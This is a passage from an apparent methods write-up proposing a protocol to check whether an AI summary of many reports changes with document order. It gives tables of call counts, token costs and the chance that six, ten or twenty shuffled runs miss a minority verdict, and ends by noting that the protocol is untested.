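|---|---|---|
| Extract from each report | 30 | 1 |
| Summarise in six orders | 6 | 6 |
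| Classify the six verdicts | 6 | 0 |
| Check coverage | 30 | 1 |
| **Total if the verdicts agree** | **72** | **8** |
| Repeat one order six times and classify | 12 | 6 |
| **Total if they disagree** | **84** | **14** |

Most of the calls are short, so together they use roughly 8 to 14 times as many tokens as producing a single summary, rather than 72 to 84 times as many.

Running the model on six orders will reveal a common disagreement but not a rare one. The table shows the chance that every run gives the majority verdict when a given share of all possible orders would produce a different verdict. It assumes that each run uses a randomly shuffled order.

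| Orders that lead to another verdict | 6 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| 3% | 83% | 74% | 54% |

The computed result is therefore a stronger safeguard than agreement among six summaries, which is weak evidence. If a medical guideline will rely on the summary, a minimum of 20 orders is more sensible. Adding 20 same-order repeats brings the total to 140 calls and 42 passes over the collection.

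News reports and tweets have no effect size to average, so the form can instead record each document's main claims and whose position it supports. The program can then count how many documents make each claim. Because each group comes first in exactly one run, the user can also check whether the summaries cover a group more fully when it comes first. If they do, the user should publish the summary that covers the groups most evenly.

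Nobody has tested this protocol as a whole, and the extraction step is the most likely to fail. Anyone who adopts it should first try it on a few published systematic reviews, where the correct combined result is known.
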